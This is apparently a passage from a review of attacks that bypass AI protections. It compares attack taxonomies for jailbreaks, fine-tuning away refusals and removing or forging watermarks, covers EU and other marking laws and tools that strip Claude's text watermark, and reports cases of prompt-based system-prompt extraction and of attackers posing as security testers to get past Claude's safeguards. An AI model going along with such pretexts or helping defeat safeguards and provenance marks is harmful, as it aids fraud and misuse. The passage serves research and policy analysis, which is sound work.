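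Verma and colleagues propose a repair in which the software generates several marked answers and a separate model that scores helpfulness and safety picks the best. Two to four candidates were enough to roughly restore the behaviour of the unmarked model, and the detector still found the mark. More candidates bring diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above a typical answer, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42. The company has to pay for every candidate, and with Aaronson's method it must first add some real randomness, or all the candidates would be identical. The repair gives up the exact guarantee of undistorted output, but the model keeps to its guardrails more reliably.

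## From 2023: attempts to classify all these attacks together

A company that watermarks its chatbot's answers and trains the chatbot to refuse some requests has to plan for attacks on both protections, but most of the research covers only one kind of attack. Wang and Luan compare their survey with six earlier ones, each limited to a single kind, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. There is also too much research to read in full. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of papers on attacks against machine learning at more than 11,000 between 2021 and July 2024.

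A good classification gives people shared terms. Lederer and colleagues found that papers on model watermarks used "fidelity", "loyalty" and "utility" for the same requirement, that the mark must not make the model less accurate. "Non-trivial ownership", however, had two meanings. Some papers used it to mean that the owner's test must not accuse innocent developers, and others that an outsider can't claim the model without knowing its mark. Two designers could both report that their watermark had this property after testing different things.

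A classification can also serve as a checklist. A designer who has prepared for attackers removing a mark might use it to notice that they could also forge one. Finally, designers can use a classification to match defences to attacks, but only if the classes reflect something that matters to the defence. Sorting attacks by file type would not help, because a stolen key opens both encrypted pictures and encrypted text.

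### Protections on a trained model

In their 2023 review of 36 protection methods, Lederer and colleagues consider only one asset, the trained model. They divide the protections by when they act. Reactive protections, such as watermarks, help an owner prove a theft afterwards. Proactive ones try to prevent unauthorised use, usually by making the model work badly for anyone without a secret.

They then divide watermarks by whether the owner needs the suspect model's weights or only its outputs. They divide access controls by what the owner changes: the weights, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) or the inputs. In one input method, the owner uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels of every picture before it enters the model. A thief who gives the stolen model unshuffled pictures gets poor predictions. InstaHide also scrambled pictures before training, but to protect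 the pictures rather than the model. Sorting by asset puts the two methods in different categories even though their techniques are similar.

Lederer's team also distinguishes two kinds of thief. One has a legal copy of the model and breaks the licence, for instance by selling access to it. The other has only used the owner's paid service and has built an imitation of the model from its answers. Among the watermarks that an owner can check from a model's answers, the team found only two designed to counter the second kind of thief.

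Their review includes a table of which attacks have defeated which watermarks. A blank cell may only mean that nobody has tried that attack on that watermark. They list 19 schemes that nobody had broken, but warn that many were new and many had faced only some of the attacks. Most access controls had faced no attacks except those their own designers devised.

### What the attacker wants and can do

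Vassilev and colleagues' classification, published by NIST in March 2025, separates predictive AI, such as an image classifier, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. Within each, it sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge.

Three attack objectives apply to both kinds of system. An availability attack stops other people from getting reliable service. An integrity attack makes the system work against its intended purpose, as an adversarial example does. A privacy attack obtains restricted information. Computer security specialists usually call this property confidentiality, but NIST follows machine-learning researchers and calls it privacy, even when the leaked information is a company's model weights.

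For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth objective, misuse. In a misuse attack, someone deliberately circumvents the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use, such as refusal training. They don't divide this category by subject because companies forbid different things, while the techniques for getting past the restrictions are often the same.

Jailbreaks fit the older categories poorly, because the service keeps running and nobody's data has to leak. A jailbreak could count as an integrity attack, since the model does something its developer tried to prevent, and Wang and Luan classify it that way when they sort attacks by objective. But that puts it in the same class as an altered stop sign that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit. The car's passengers need the system to answer correctly, whereas a jailbreak may produce a correct answer that the developer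 wanted to withhold. The separate category therefore seems worth having.

An attacker on a generative system may have one or more of four capabilities:

- sending queries to the model;
- altering some of its training data;
- altering outside material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page;
- changing the model itself.

Limiting queries helps against jailbreaks, which require only queries, but not against training away a model's refusals, which requires changing the model.

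Some techniques appear in more than one category. NIST's index deliberately lists prompt injection under all four objectives, because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, corrupt its answers, extract private data or obtain forbidden help. This overlap causes little confusion when the attacker's aim is known, but a security team that has only seen a suspicious prompt may have to consider all four.

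### Four directions between data and models

Wang and Luan, whose survey appeared in March 2026, sort attacks by direction:

- **Data to data:** recovering encrypted data without the key, or removing a watermark.
- **Data to model:** poisoning the training data, fine-tuning a model to make it harmful, or jailbreaking it.
- **Model to data:** reconstructing training data from a model, finding out whether a particular record was in it, or getting the model to repeat it.
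- **Model to model:** imitating a model through extraction.

The directions are most useful for showing how one attack can lead to another. Someone who has imitated a company's model (model to model) can query the imitation without limit and try to reconstruct the original training data (model to data). Defences can also have effects in other directions. According to Wang and Luan, watermarking a language model's output can make the model less likely to repeat its training text word for word. Training a model to resist adversarial examples may make it easier to imitate.

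The scheme has more trouble with jailbreaks. Wang and Luan's formulas for the attacks in the data-to-model class, in simplified notation, show why:

In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker chooses data D′ so that training on D and D′ together gives weights θ′ that produce harmful answers. In a jailbreak, the attacker leaves the weights θ unchanged and chooses a prompt x′ so that the answer f_θ(x′) is harmful.

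Wang and Luan write that data-to-model attacks cause models to "internalize unintended objectives". Fine-tuning can do that, but a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model.

The survey also places jailbreaks in a second class, data-to-data attacks. Its general description of bypass attacks, which fall under this class, lists "safety bypassed" as one form of success, alongside a broken cipher and an undetectable watermark. A later table includes jailbreak success among the measures for data-to-data attacks. The same table describes the data-to-model attacker as able to influence training or fine-tuning data, which a jailbreaker doesn't need to do.

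One could even argue for a third direction. An attacker who tries to make a model repeat its training data also chooses prompts and leaves the weights unchanged, but Wang and Luan classify that attack as model to data. It differs from a jailbreak mainly in what the attacker wants from the answer. Classification by direction therefore depends partly on the attacker's objective, which NIST states openly.

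### Whether the split helps

A practical reason to separate jailbreaks from decryption and watermark removal is that a company can interfere with a jailbreak of a chatbot it hosts, but the owner of an encrypted file or watermarked picture can't interfere with someone working on it at home.

Wang and Luan's directions don't follow that line, however. Wang and Luan put jailbreaks in the same class as harmful fine-tuning, which an attacker can also do on their own computer if the model's weights are public. Their general formula for data-to-model attacks requires the malicious data to resemble ordinary data, so that nobody notices it. That requirement makes sense for an attacker who uploads data to a company's fine-tuning service, but not for someone retraining a downloaded model, who has nobody to hide from. Similarly, removing suspicious examples from the training data, which Wang and Luan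 list as a partial defence against harmful fine-tuning, works only if the defender controls the training.

The split also hides what harmful fine-tuning has in common with watermark removal. The survey presents results in which researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 1,000 examples for a harmless task. When the share of harmful examples went from zero to a fifth, the model's harmful score rose from 48.6 to 60.0 and its accuracy on the task stayed at 94.2%. The protection weakened while the model remained just as useful, which is the pattern that defines a bypass.

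Classifying attacks by direction might still be useful if it led readers to the right defences. Wang and Luan provide a table for this, but its rows don't include decryption or watermark removal, the two main attacks in their data-to-data class, though their text discusses defences against both. The split helps readers trace how attacks combine, but it doesn't help them decide what counts as a bypass.

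### Five cases in three schemes

The differences are easier to see with particular attacks. Suppose that five people do the following:

- One recovers the scans in an encrypted hospital dataset without the key.
- One strips the watermark from an AI-generated image.
- One adds a company's watermark to a photograph that the company had nothing to do with.
- One jailbreaks a hosted chatbot.
- One downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it until it stops refusing.

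| Case | By protection on a model (Lederer's team, 2023) | By objective (NIST, 2025) | By direction (Wang and Luan, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypted dataset | No place | No place | Data to data, as decryption |
| Image stripped of its mark | No place | No place; watermarking appears as a defence | Data to data, as watermark removal |
| Forged mark | No place | No place | No place; the direction fits, but neither class does |
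| Jailbreak | No place | Misuse, through queries | Two places: data to model, and data to data |
| Open model fine-tuned to stop refusing | No place; fine-tuning appears as a way to remove marks | Misuse, through control of the model | Data to model, as harmful fine-tuning |

The 2023 scheme's column is blank because its subject is narrower. Lederer and colleagues mention marks on training data and on a model's output but set them aside. The scheme would have a place for the first attacker if they had unlocked an encrypted model, and for the second if they had stripped the mark from a copied one. The review also covers a defence relevant to the fifth case. In this defence, the owner deliberately makes a model so fragile that even a little fine-tuning ruins its predictions. Its designers wanted to stop other people from adapting a model to new tasks, but the aim resembles that of the tamper-resistant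 training described earlier.

NIST omits the decrypted dataset partly on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional hacking to existing cybersecurity classifications, and they limit their privacy attacks to leaks from deployed models. This is reasonable for an ordinary cipher, which cryptographers already know how to classify, but less so for disguises such as InstaHide, which researchers invented for machine learning and ordinary security checklists are unlikely to cover.

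It is more surprising that the stripped image has no clear class. Vassilev and colleagues recommend watermarking as one way to limit the harm from misuse and warn that many attacks on it have high success rates, but they give those attacks no class of their own. Misuse doesn't quite fit, because a watermark doesn't restrict what anyone can do with the model. Removal could count as evasion, NIST's class for adversarial examples, if the watermark detector is a trained classifier. But a detector that only counts favoured words is not a trained model, so removing the watermark it looks for would not fit any class.

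None of the three schemes has a class for forged watermarks. This is a step backwards from the 2001 classification of attacks on media watermarks, which had a class for attacks that undermine what a mark proves while the detector still works. Forgery does not fit Wang and Luan's data-to-data attacks, which they define as undoing a protection, because a forger needs the protection to work. An engineer who used any of these schemes as a complete checklist could release a watermark that was hard to remove but easy to forge.

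### Revisions, and MITRE's catalogue

NIST's report is also slightly inconsistent about the fifth case. Its diagram of attacks on generative AI shows both jailbreaking and "fine-tuning circumvention" under misuse, but its index lists only prompt injection there, so a reader who looked up misuse only in the index would not find the attack on open weights.

NIST has not corrected this in a new edition. Its web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists a corrected file from April 2025, which changed the authors' affiliations and the figure descriptions. In June 2025 NIST added a note about an error on page x. The index begins on that page, and the misuse entry is on the next one.

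MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, changes much more often. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, began it in 2020. It sorts attacks first by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, and then by technique. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which range from gathering information about a target to damaging its systems. Many correspond to tactics in MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks, so a security team can track a stolen password and a poisoned model as parts of the same break-in.

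The tactics suit bypass attacks less well, because their definitions don't settle where a jailbreak belongs. MITRE defines "Defense Evasion", the closest match by name, as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. A jailbreak fits that definition only if a chatbot's filters count as security software. It could also count as "Privilege Escalation", the tactic of gaining higher-level permissions, if getting forbidden help counts as gaining a permission.

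Stealing the hospital's encrypted files would fall under "Collection" and "Exfiltration", but no tactic covers breaking the cipher afterwards. Someone who forges a watermark, or removes one from a picture found online, may never enter the company's systems, so a catalogue organised around break-ins barely covers either attack.

MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. The project behind the release helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and added more than ten defences, with a focus on language models and agents. Frequent additions don't fix a missing category, but they do make ATLAS a better source for recent attacks than a report from March 2025.

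### Choosing a scheme

The review by Lederer and colleagues is a good starting point for an engineer who wants to protect a model that customers will run themselves, because it turns its scheme into practical questions. These include whether the owner will be able to inspect a suspect model's weights, whether the owner needs to know which customer leaked a copy, and whether the model is already trained. A company that sells a model to twenty hospitals and wants to trace leaks would conclude from these questions that it should put a different mark in each copy and choose a kind that survives fine-tuning. The methods in the review are now old, and most were for image classifiers, but the questions still apply.

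The same questions are of little use to an engineer who runs a chatbot. NIST's scheme is more useful, because each attacker capability corresponds to something the company can control: who may send queries, who may upload training data, which web pages the model reads and who can change the weights. Vassilev and colleagues also arrange their defences against prompt attacks by stage, from training to monitoring after release, and advise designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. The engineer can check ATLAS for techniques that have appeared since NIST's report was published.

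NIST's scheme also suits a regulator best, because its main categories describe what goes wrong instead of how the attacker caused it. A rule about circumventing a system's restrictions would still apply when someone invents a new kind of jailbreak. Wang and Luan's directions would be hard to use in a rule, since the same jailbreak could fall into two classes.

The misuse category covers only restrictions that the owner has chosen to impose. If a developer never trains its model to refuse requests for help with fraud, a fraudster who gets that help has not circumvented anything. A regulator who counted only misuse attacks could therefore make the least protected model look like the safest. The regulator also has to count requests that succeed without any attack. Any rule about watermarks needs its own definitions of removal and forgery.

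Wang and Luan's scheme is the most useful for researchers, despite the problem with jailbreaks. It covers more of the five cases than the others and suggests experiments that a study of one attack would miss, such as testing whether a defence against one attack makes another easier. Wang and Luan propose testing defences against several attacks at once or in sequence, with at least one adaptive attacker.

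Such tests will also need common measures, which a classification can't provide. The survey's results for watermark removal measure how closely the cleaned picture matches the original, while its results for fine-tuning measure how harmful the model's answers become. These measures can't be converted into each other, so to compare how badly the two protections failed, a researcher would first have to decide how much a lost watermark matters compared with a harmful answer.

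## In 2026: compulsory marking, and why people remove marks and bypass safeguards

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has required companies to mark the text, pictures, video and sound that their AI systems produce (Article 50). Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text to comply, and within days developers were offering tools to remove it. One of them explained his motives to the press, which is useful because technical papers on attacks rarely examine motives.

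### Who has to mark what

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. Providers must mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If an advertising agency uses a commercial generator to make a realistic video of a politician, the agency has to add a visible label, and the generator's developer has to add the mark that software can detect.

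Providers do not have to mark standard edits, such as spelling corrections, or changes that leave the user's material substantially as it was. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Six independent experts turned this into practical commitments in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Companies can choose whether to sign. According to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, regulators will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, which makes enforcement more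 predictable for those companies. About 190 organisations had signed by mid-August.

The Commission also wrote guidelines on interpreting Article 50, but approved their content only on 20 July. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only once it has formally adopted them in all the EU's languages. Companies therefore had to start complying before the guidelines applied.

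### Why one mark is not enough

Signatories normally have to use at least two layers of marking, because no single method currently meets all four of the law's requirements. One layer is provenance metadata, a signed record stored with the file. Anyone with the right software can verify the signature, and the record can state which system made the file and when, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. The other layer is a watermark in the content itself, which is meant to survive screenshots and compression, but detecting it gives only a statistical result. Companies have no common standard for watermarks, so one company's detector usually can't read another company's watermarks.

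Text that people copy into an email has no file to hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The Code requires one only for text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which is still short for a reliable test. With the favoured-word method described earlier, 200 freely chosen tokens of which 60% are favoured give a z of about 2.8, and about one unmarked text in 430 would score as high by chance. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks in such text may be less reliable, so they let companies restrict the detector to verified experts.

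The marks should withstand ordinary processing, which for text includes paraphrasing and repeated translation. Companies must also assess how well the marks resist deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto other content. This means the Code covers forgery, which the three classifications in the previous section left out. It sets no minimum score, and until there are recognised benchmarks, companies can use their own benchmarks to test their marks. Two signatories could therefore both claim to comply even if one company's watermark were much easier to remove than the other's.

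Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools for circumventing the marks. Their terms of use must forbid people from deliberately removing metadata, except for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. Developers of open-source models only have to mention this as good practice in their documentation.

### Who can use the detectors

Each signatory must provide a free way to check for its own marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of an expensive detector, but not regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or independent researchers.

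Someone checking an unfamiliar picture would still have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They could, for example, share a detection service or mark the content with a public signpost that shows which detector to use. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that the second draft made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for pictures, video and sound, while the final Code makes it one option among several.

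A detector that anyone can query also helps attackers, as it did in the music industry's challenge in 2000. Restricting access makes marks harder to remove, but a school may then be able to run a test on a student's essay that the student can't repeat.

### What Claude's watermark can show

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains that the company uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text. The detector estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it can't identify text from another company's model. The mark contains no information about the user.

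How strongly Claude marks a text depends on how many of the words it chose. If a novelist asks it to correct only the punctuation, it may change too little for the mark to be detected. If it translates the whole novel, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark even though a person invented the story.

The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a person wrote something. Suppose half of a school's essays come from AI, 40% of those come from marked models, and the detector recognises three quarters of the marked essays. Out of 200 essays, 100 come from AI, and the detector flags 30 of them. Of the other 170 essays, 70 come from AI, so a clean result lowers the chance of AI use only from 50% to 41%.

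Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite, in which every word changes, removes the mark, while light editing probably doesn't. It adds that whether the rewritten text still counts as AI-generated is arguable. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another AI model is still AI-generated, even though it no longer carries the mark that showed this.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, finds this hard to believe, since websites often treat visitors differently by country. But the AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it, and Anthropic can't know where a customer will send a paragraph.

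Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that mark text, although six of the older ones may not do so reliably under some settings. Anyone can check a file for Claude's metadata for free. The text detector is still in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations.

### Removal tools within days

By 13 August, one watermark removal project had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with stars. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the project had more than 14,000 stars six days later and that US searches for such tools had risen 60% in a week. These figures indicate interest in the tools but don't measure how many people removed a watermark.

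Few of the tools could be shown to work. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Bleeping Computer, reports that they often removed only metadata or hidden characters. Anthropic puts no hidden characters in Claude's text, so removing such characters does not affect its watermark. The developer of the most popular tool admitted at first that the part meant to handle word choices did not work yet. Stanciuc describes a version that did change the wording, but it came with no guarantee of removing the watermark.

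Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the software worked, because the company had not released a detector. Its announcement also referred to future models, so the developers may have had little marked text to practise on. They were attempting what the first section calls a no-box attack, the hardest kind, and their users had to trust unverified software.

### Objecting to the mark, and fearing what readers will think

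The developer of that tool, an entrepreneur in Paris, told Business Insider that he supported attributing content but opposed this method. He said it "treats authorship as a binary thing", since it marks text whether Claude wrote it or helped to edit it. Anthropic itself says that the mark doesn't distinguish between the two.

Others worried about their reputations. The legal scholar Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, reports that some fiction writers feared a mark would make readers think AI had written their books. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office that uses Claude only to tidy a release that a person drafted. Masnick expects people hostile to all uses of AI to cite watermarks when accusing honest writers of cheating. He also thinks many who complained simply wanted to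 cheat, and he has no sympathy for them.

Edwards blames what readers wrongly infer from a watermark more than she blames Anthropic, and advises anyone whose reputation a watermark would ruin not to use Claude. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that dozens of people posted about cancelling, but that Anthropic had seen no broader trend.

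Privacy may also be a motive, though there is less evidence for it. Edwards routinely strips the metadata from Word documents before posting them online, and Bontcheva and colleagues ask companies to keep private details out of the records that mark AI content. If Anthropic's description of Claude's text watermark is accurate, removing it does nothing to protect a person's anonymity, but people who want to stay anonymous may not trust that description.

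### Money, deception and forbidden help

Sellers in China were offering to remove AI labels from pictures for 1 to 10 yuan, according to the newspaper investigation *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026). The newspaper made AI pictures of handmade jewellery for an imaginary shop and posted them on several social platforms, which labelled them as AI-generated within ten minutes. The platforms did not label the same pictures after the newspaper had processed them with the tools it bought. Within days the shop had gained followers, and one person had asked how to buy the earrings.

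The newspaper took no one's money, but a fraudster could have. The test also shows why a claim that a mark was removed should specify the detector. Experts told the newspaper that platforms mostly check metadata, because examining every picture closely would be slow and expensive. The tools defeated that routine check, which was enough to offer nonexistent earrings for sale, but one expert said they would not have erased a proper watermark in the pixels.

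Visible marks are even easier to remove. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes websites that needed only minutes to remove the logo from videos made with OpenAI's generator. Experts worried that this would help scammers and spread disinformation.

Other people want the protected work itself. Digital Camera World has complained that removal software makes it easier to steal from photographers, who put visible marks on their pictures partly to stop people using them without paying. A competitor may likewise want to copy a chatbot. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued its rival Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. It alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a health professional to get access, then used deceptive prompts to make the chatbot reveal its confidential instructions.

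In a lawsuit filed in Virginia in December 2024, Microsoft alleged that a group had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold access. Some of the buyers allegedly made sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. If the allegations are right, the sellers wanted money and the buyers wanted images that the safeguards would have blocked.

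However, wanting help that a filter blocks can be legitimate, because filters also stop honest users. For example, a chemistry teacher who tries to get around a mistaken refusal wants an answer the developer would have been willing to give.

### Curiosity and research

For a 2025 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed dozens of people from many backgrounds who try to make language models misbehave. They did it mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly out of concern about the harm that models might do. They worked mostly by hand, built on tricks that others had shared, and looked for the limits of what a model would do. Many of them valued a forbidden answer mainly as proof that they had found a way to get it.

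Security researchers attack protections to test the owners' claims. Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, who helped develop the attack that removed several companies' image watermarks, says AI companies typically keep their watermarking schemes secret. Outsiders can't judge a scheme from its design, so they have to test it. The researchers who attacked protected processors (see the section on encryption) similarly showed that attestation keys could leak.

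The best-known dispute over motives for breaking encryption began in 1999, when a Norwegian teenager helped write a program that decrypted DVDs. He said he wanted to play his own discs on a Linux computer, for which there was no licensed player. Film companies saw the program as a tool for piracy. Both could be right, because he couldn't control how others used it once it was public.

### How far to believe the reasons people give

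People who agree to an interview about jailbreaking are not a random sample of those who do it. Someone who wants help with a fraud has little reason to talk to a researcher, and Inie and her co-authors define the activity they studied as non-malicious. Their work is good evidence that curiosity motivates many people, but it can't show what share of jailbreaks curiosity accounts for. Court filings are biased towards malicious motives, because the company that is suing describes why the defendants acted.

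Attackers also pose as researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. To get past Claude's safeguards, they pretended to be a security company carrying out defensive tests.

People's actions are usually better evidence of their motives than their explanations are. An attacker who reports a weakness privately, tests only their own account and earns nothing from it is behaving as a researcher would, unlike one who uses stolen credentials and charges customers. The team that defeated the music industry's watermarks gave up a possible prize so that it could publish, which few people would do just to maintain a cover story. Edwards similarly says that whether British prosecutors believed the Paris developer was acting in the public interest would probably depend on whether he made money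 from his tool.

People who download a tool may not share its developer's motive, even if that motive was honest. A tool written by a developer who dislikes having his work marked works equally well for a student who is cheating or a seller of earrings that don't exist. Lawmakers have therefore often regulated what a tool is for rather than why somebody made it.

### Law against circumvention

Laws can deter people that technical protections can't stop, especially those who advertise a service under their own name. But Article 50 does little against people who remove marks. Edwards explains that it binds companies that provide or use AI systems, so an outsider who publishes a removal tool doesn't breach it. Anthropic could argue that the developer broke its terms of service, which forbid customers to bypass its protective measures, but she doubts it would want the bad publicity of suing him.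 She also thinks the existence of such tools doesn't put Anthropic in breach, because the law requires only what is technically feasible.

The main US law on circumvention is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids distributing a tool that is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. In 2000 a federal judge in New York applied the section to the DVD program and ruled that it did not matter whether its developers had wanted to play films on Linux. Norwegian courts acquitted the teenager in 2003, partly because he was entitled to play discs he had bought.

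Section 1201 applies more clearly to some of the three families than to others. It clearly covers encryption on a film, but its application to encrypted model weights is less certain because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. A watermark that only identifies a picture doesn't control access to anything, and it is debatable whether a guardrail does. Microsoft's lawsuit includes a claim under section 1201, but it also relies on computer fraud laws, which fit stolen credentials better.

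Section 1202 protects copyright information, such as the name of a work's author. It forbids removing this information without permission if the remover knows, or has reason to know, that doing so will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A clear example is a thief who cuts a photographer's name off a picture and sells the picture. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. But a mark that identifies Claude doesn't name an author, because copyright requires a human author, as a US appeals court confirmed in 2025. If nobody owns the copyright in a text, removing its watermark can't help anyone infringe it.

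News publishers have sued OpenAI under the same section. In 2024 one federal judge in New York let The Intercept pursue a claim that the company had removed authors' names and other copyright information from articles it used for training. Another dismissed a similar case by Raw Story because the publisher had not shown concrete harm, so removing such information can be unlawful and still be hard to challenge in court.

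California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Developers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in pictures, video and sound, and offer a free detector. The marking rules don't cover text, although Edwards describes the law as covering it. If a developer learns that a customer who licensed its generator has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data from content if they can avoid it. As Edwards notes, the law has no criminal penalties for someone who writes a removal tool.

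Article 10 of China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. Yet nine months after the rules took effect, 尹 found dozens of these tools openly on sale, and they were still inexpensive.

### The case for protected testing

A law broad enough to cover every seller of removal tools can also cover people who test whether protections work. In 2001, the music industry used the DMCA to threaten Felten's team. The act has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but the security testing exception requires the owner's permission, which the owner of a weak product may not want to give.

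The US Copyright Office reviews temporary exemptions to section 1201 every three years. Since 2015 one has covered good-faith security research on software. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The office agreed that the work was important but recommended against an exemption. It found that the researchers' main problem was that companies could suspend their accounts, which an exemption would not change. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue them.

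In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked leading developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing safeguards. Companies could make these promises without a new law. The researchers argued that fear of losing access discourages independent work, and that a company that picks its own testers may favour friendly ones. If outsiders can't try to bypass a safeguard, the public has to rely on the developer's own figures.

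Companies have reasons to hesitate. A promise to researchers would attract impostors, like the hackers who posed as security testers, and a company that sees only the requests may be unable to tell a real test of a weapons filter from an attempt to build a weapon. Publishing a successful attack can also help people who would never have found it themselves, particularly if the weakness is in an open-weight model that the developer can no longer repair. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, and that protection should depend on following rules for responsible disclosure. But vetting takes time, and it could exclude the hobbyists whom Inie and her co-authors interviewed, many of whom have no institution to vouch for them.

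Impostors are a risk mainly under the promise about accounts, because a fraudster who keeps an account can keep trying. A promise not to sue is less risky because the company can still block anyone who looks dangerous, and can decide afterwards whether the person deserved the protection based on what they did with the results.
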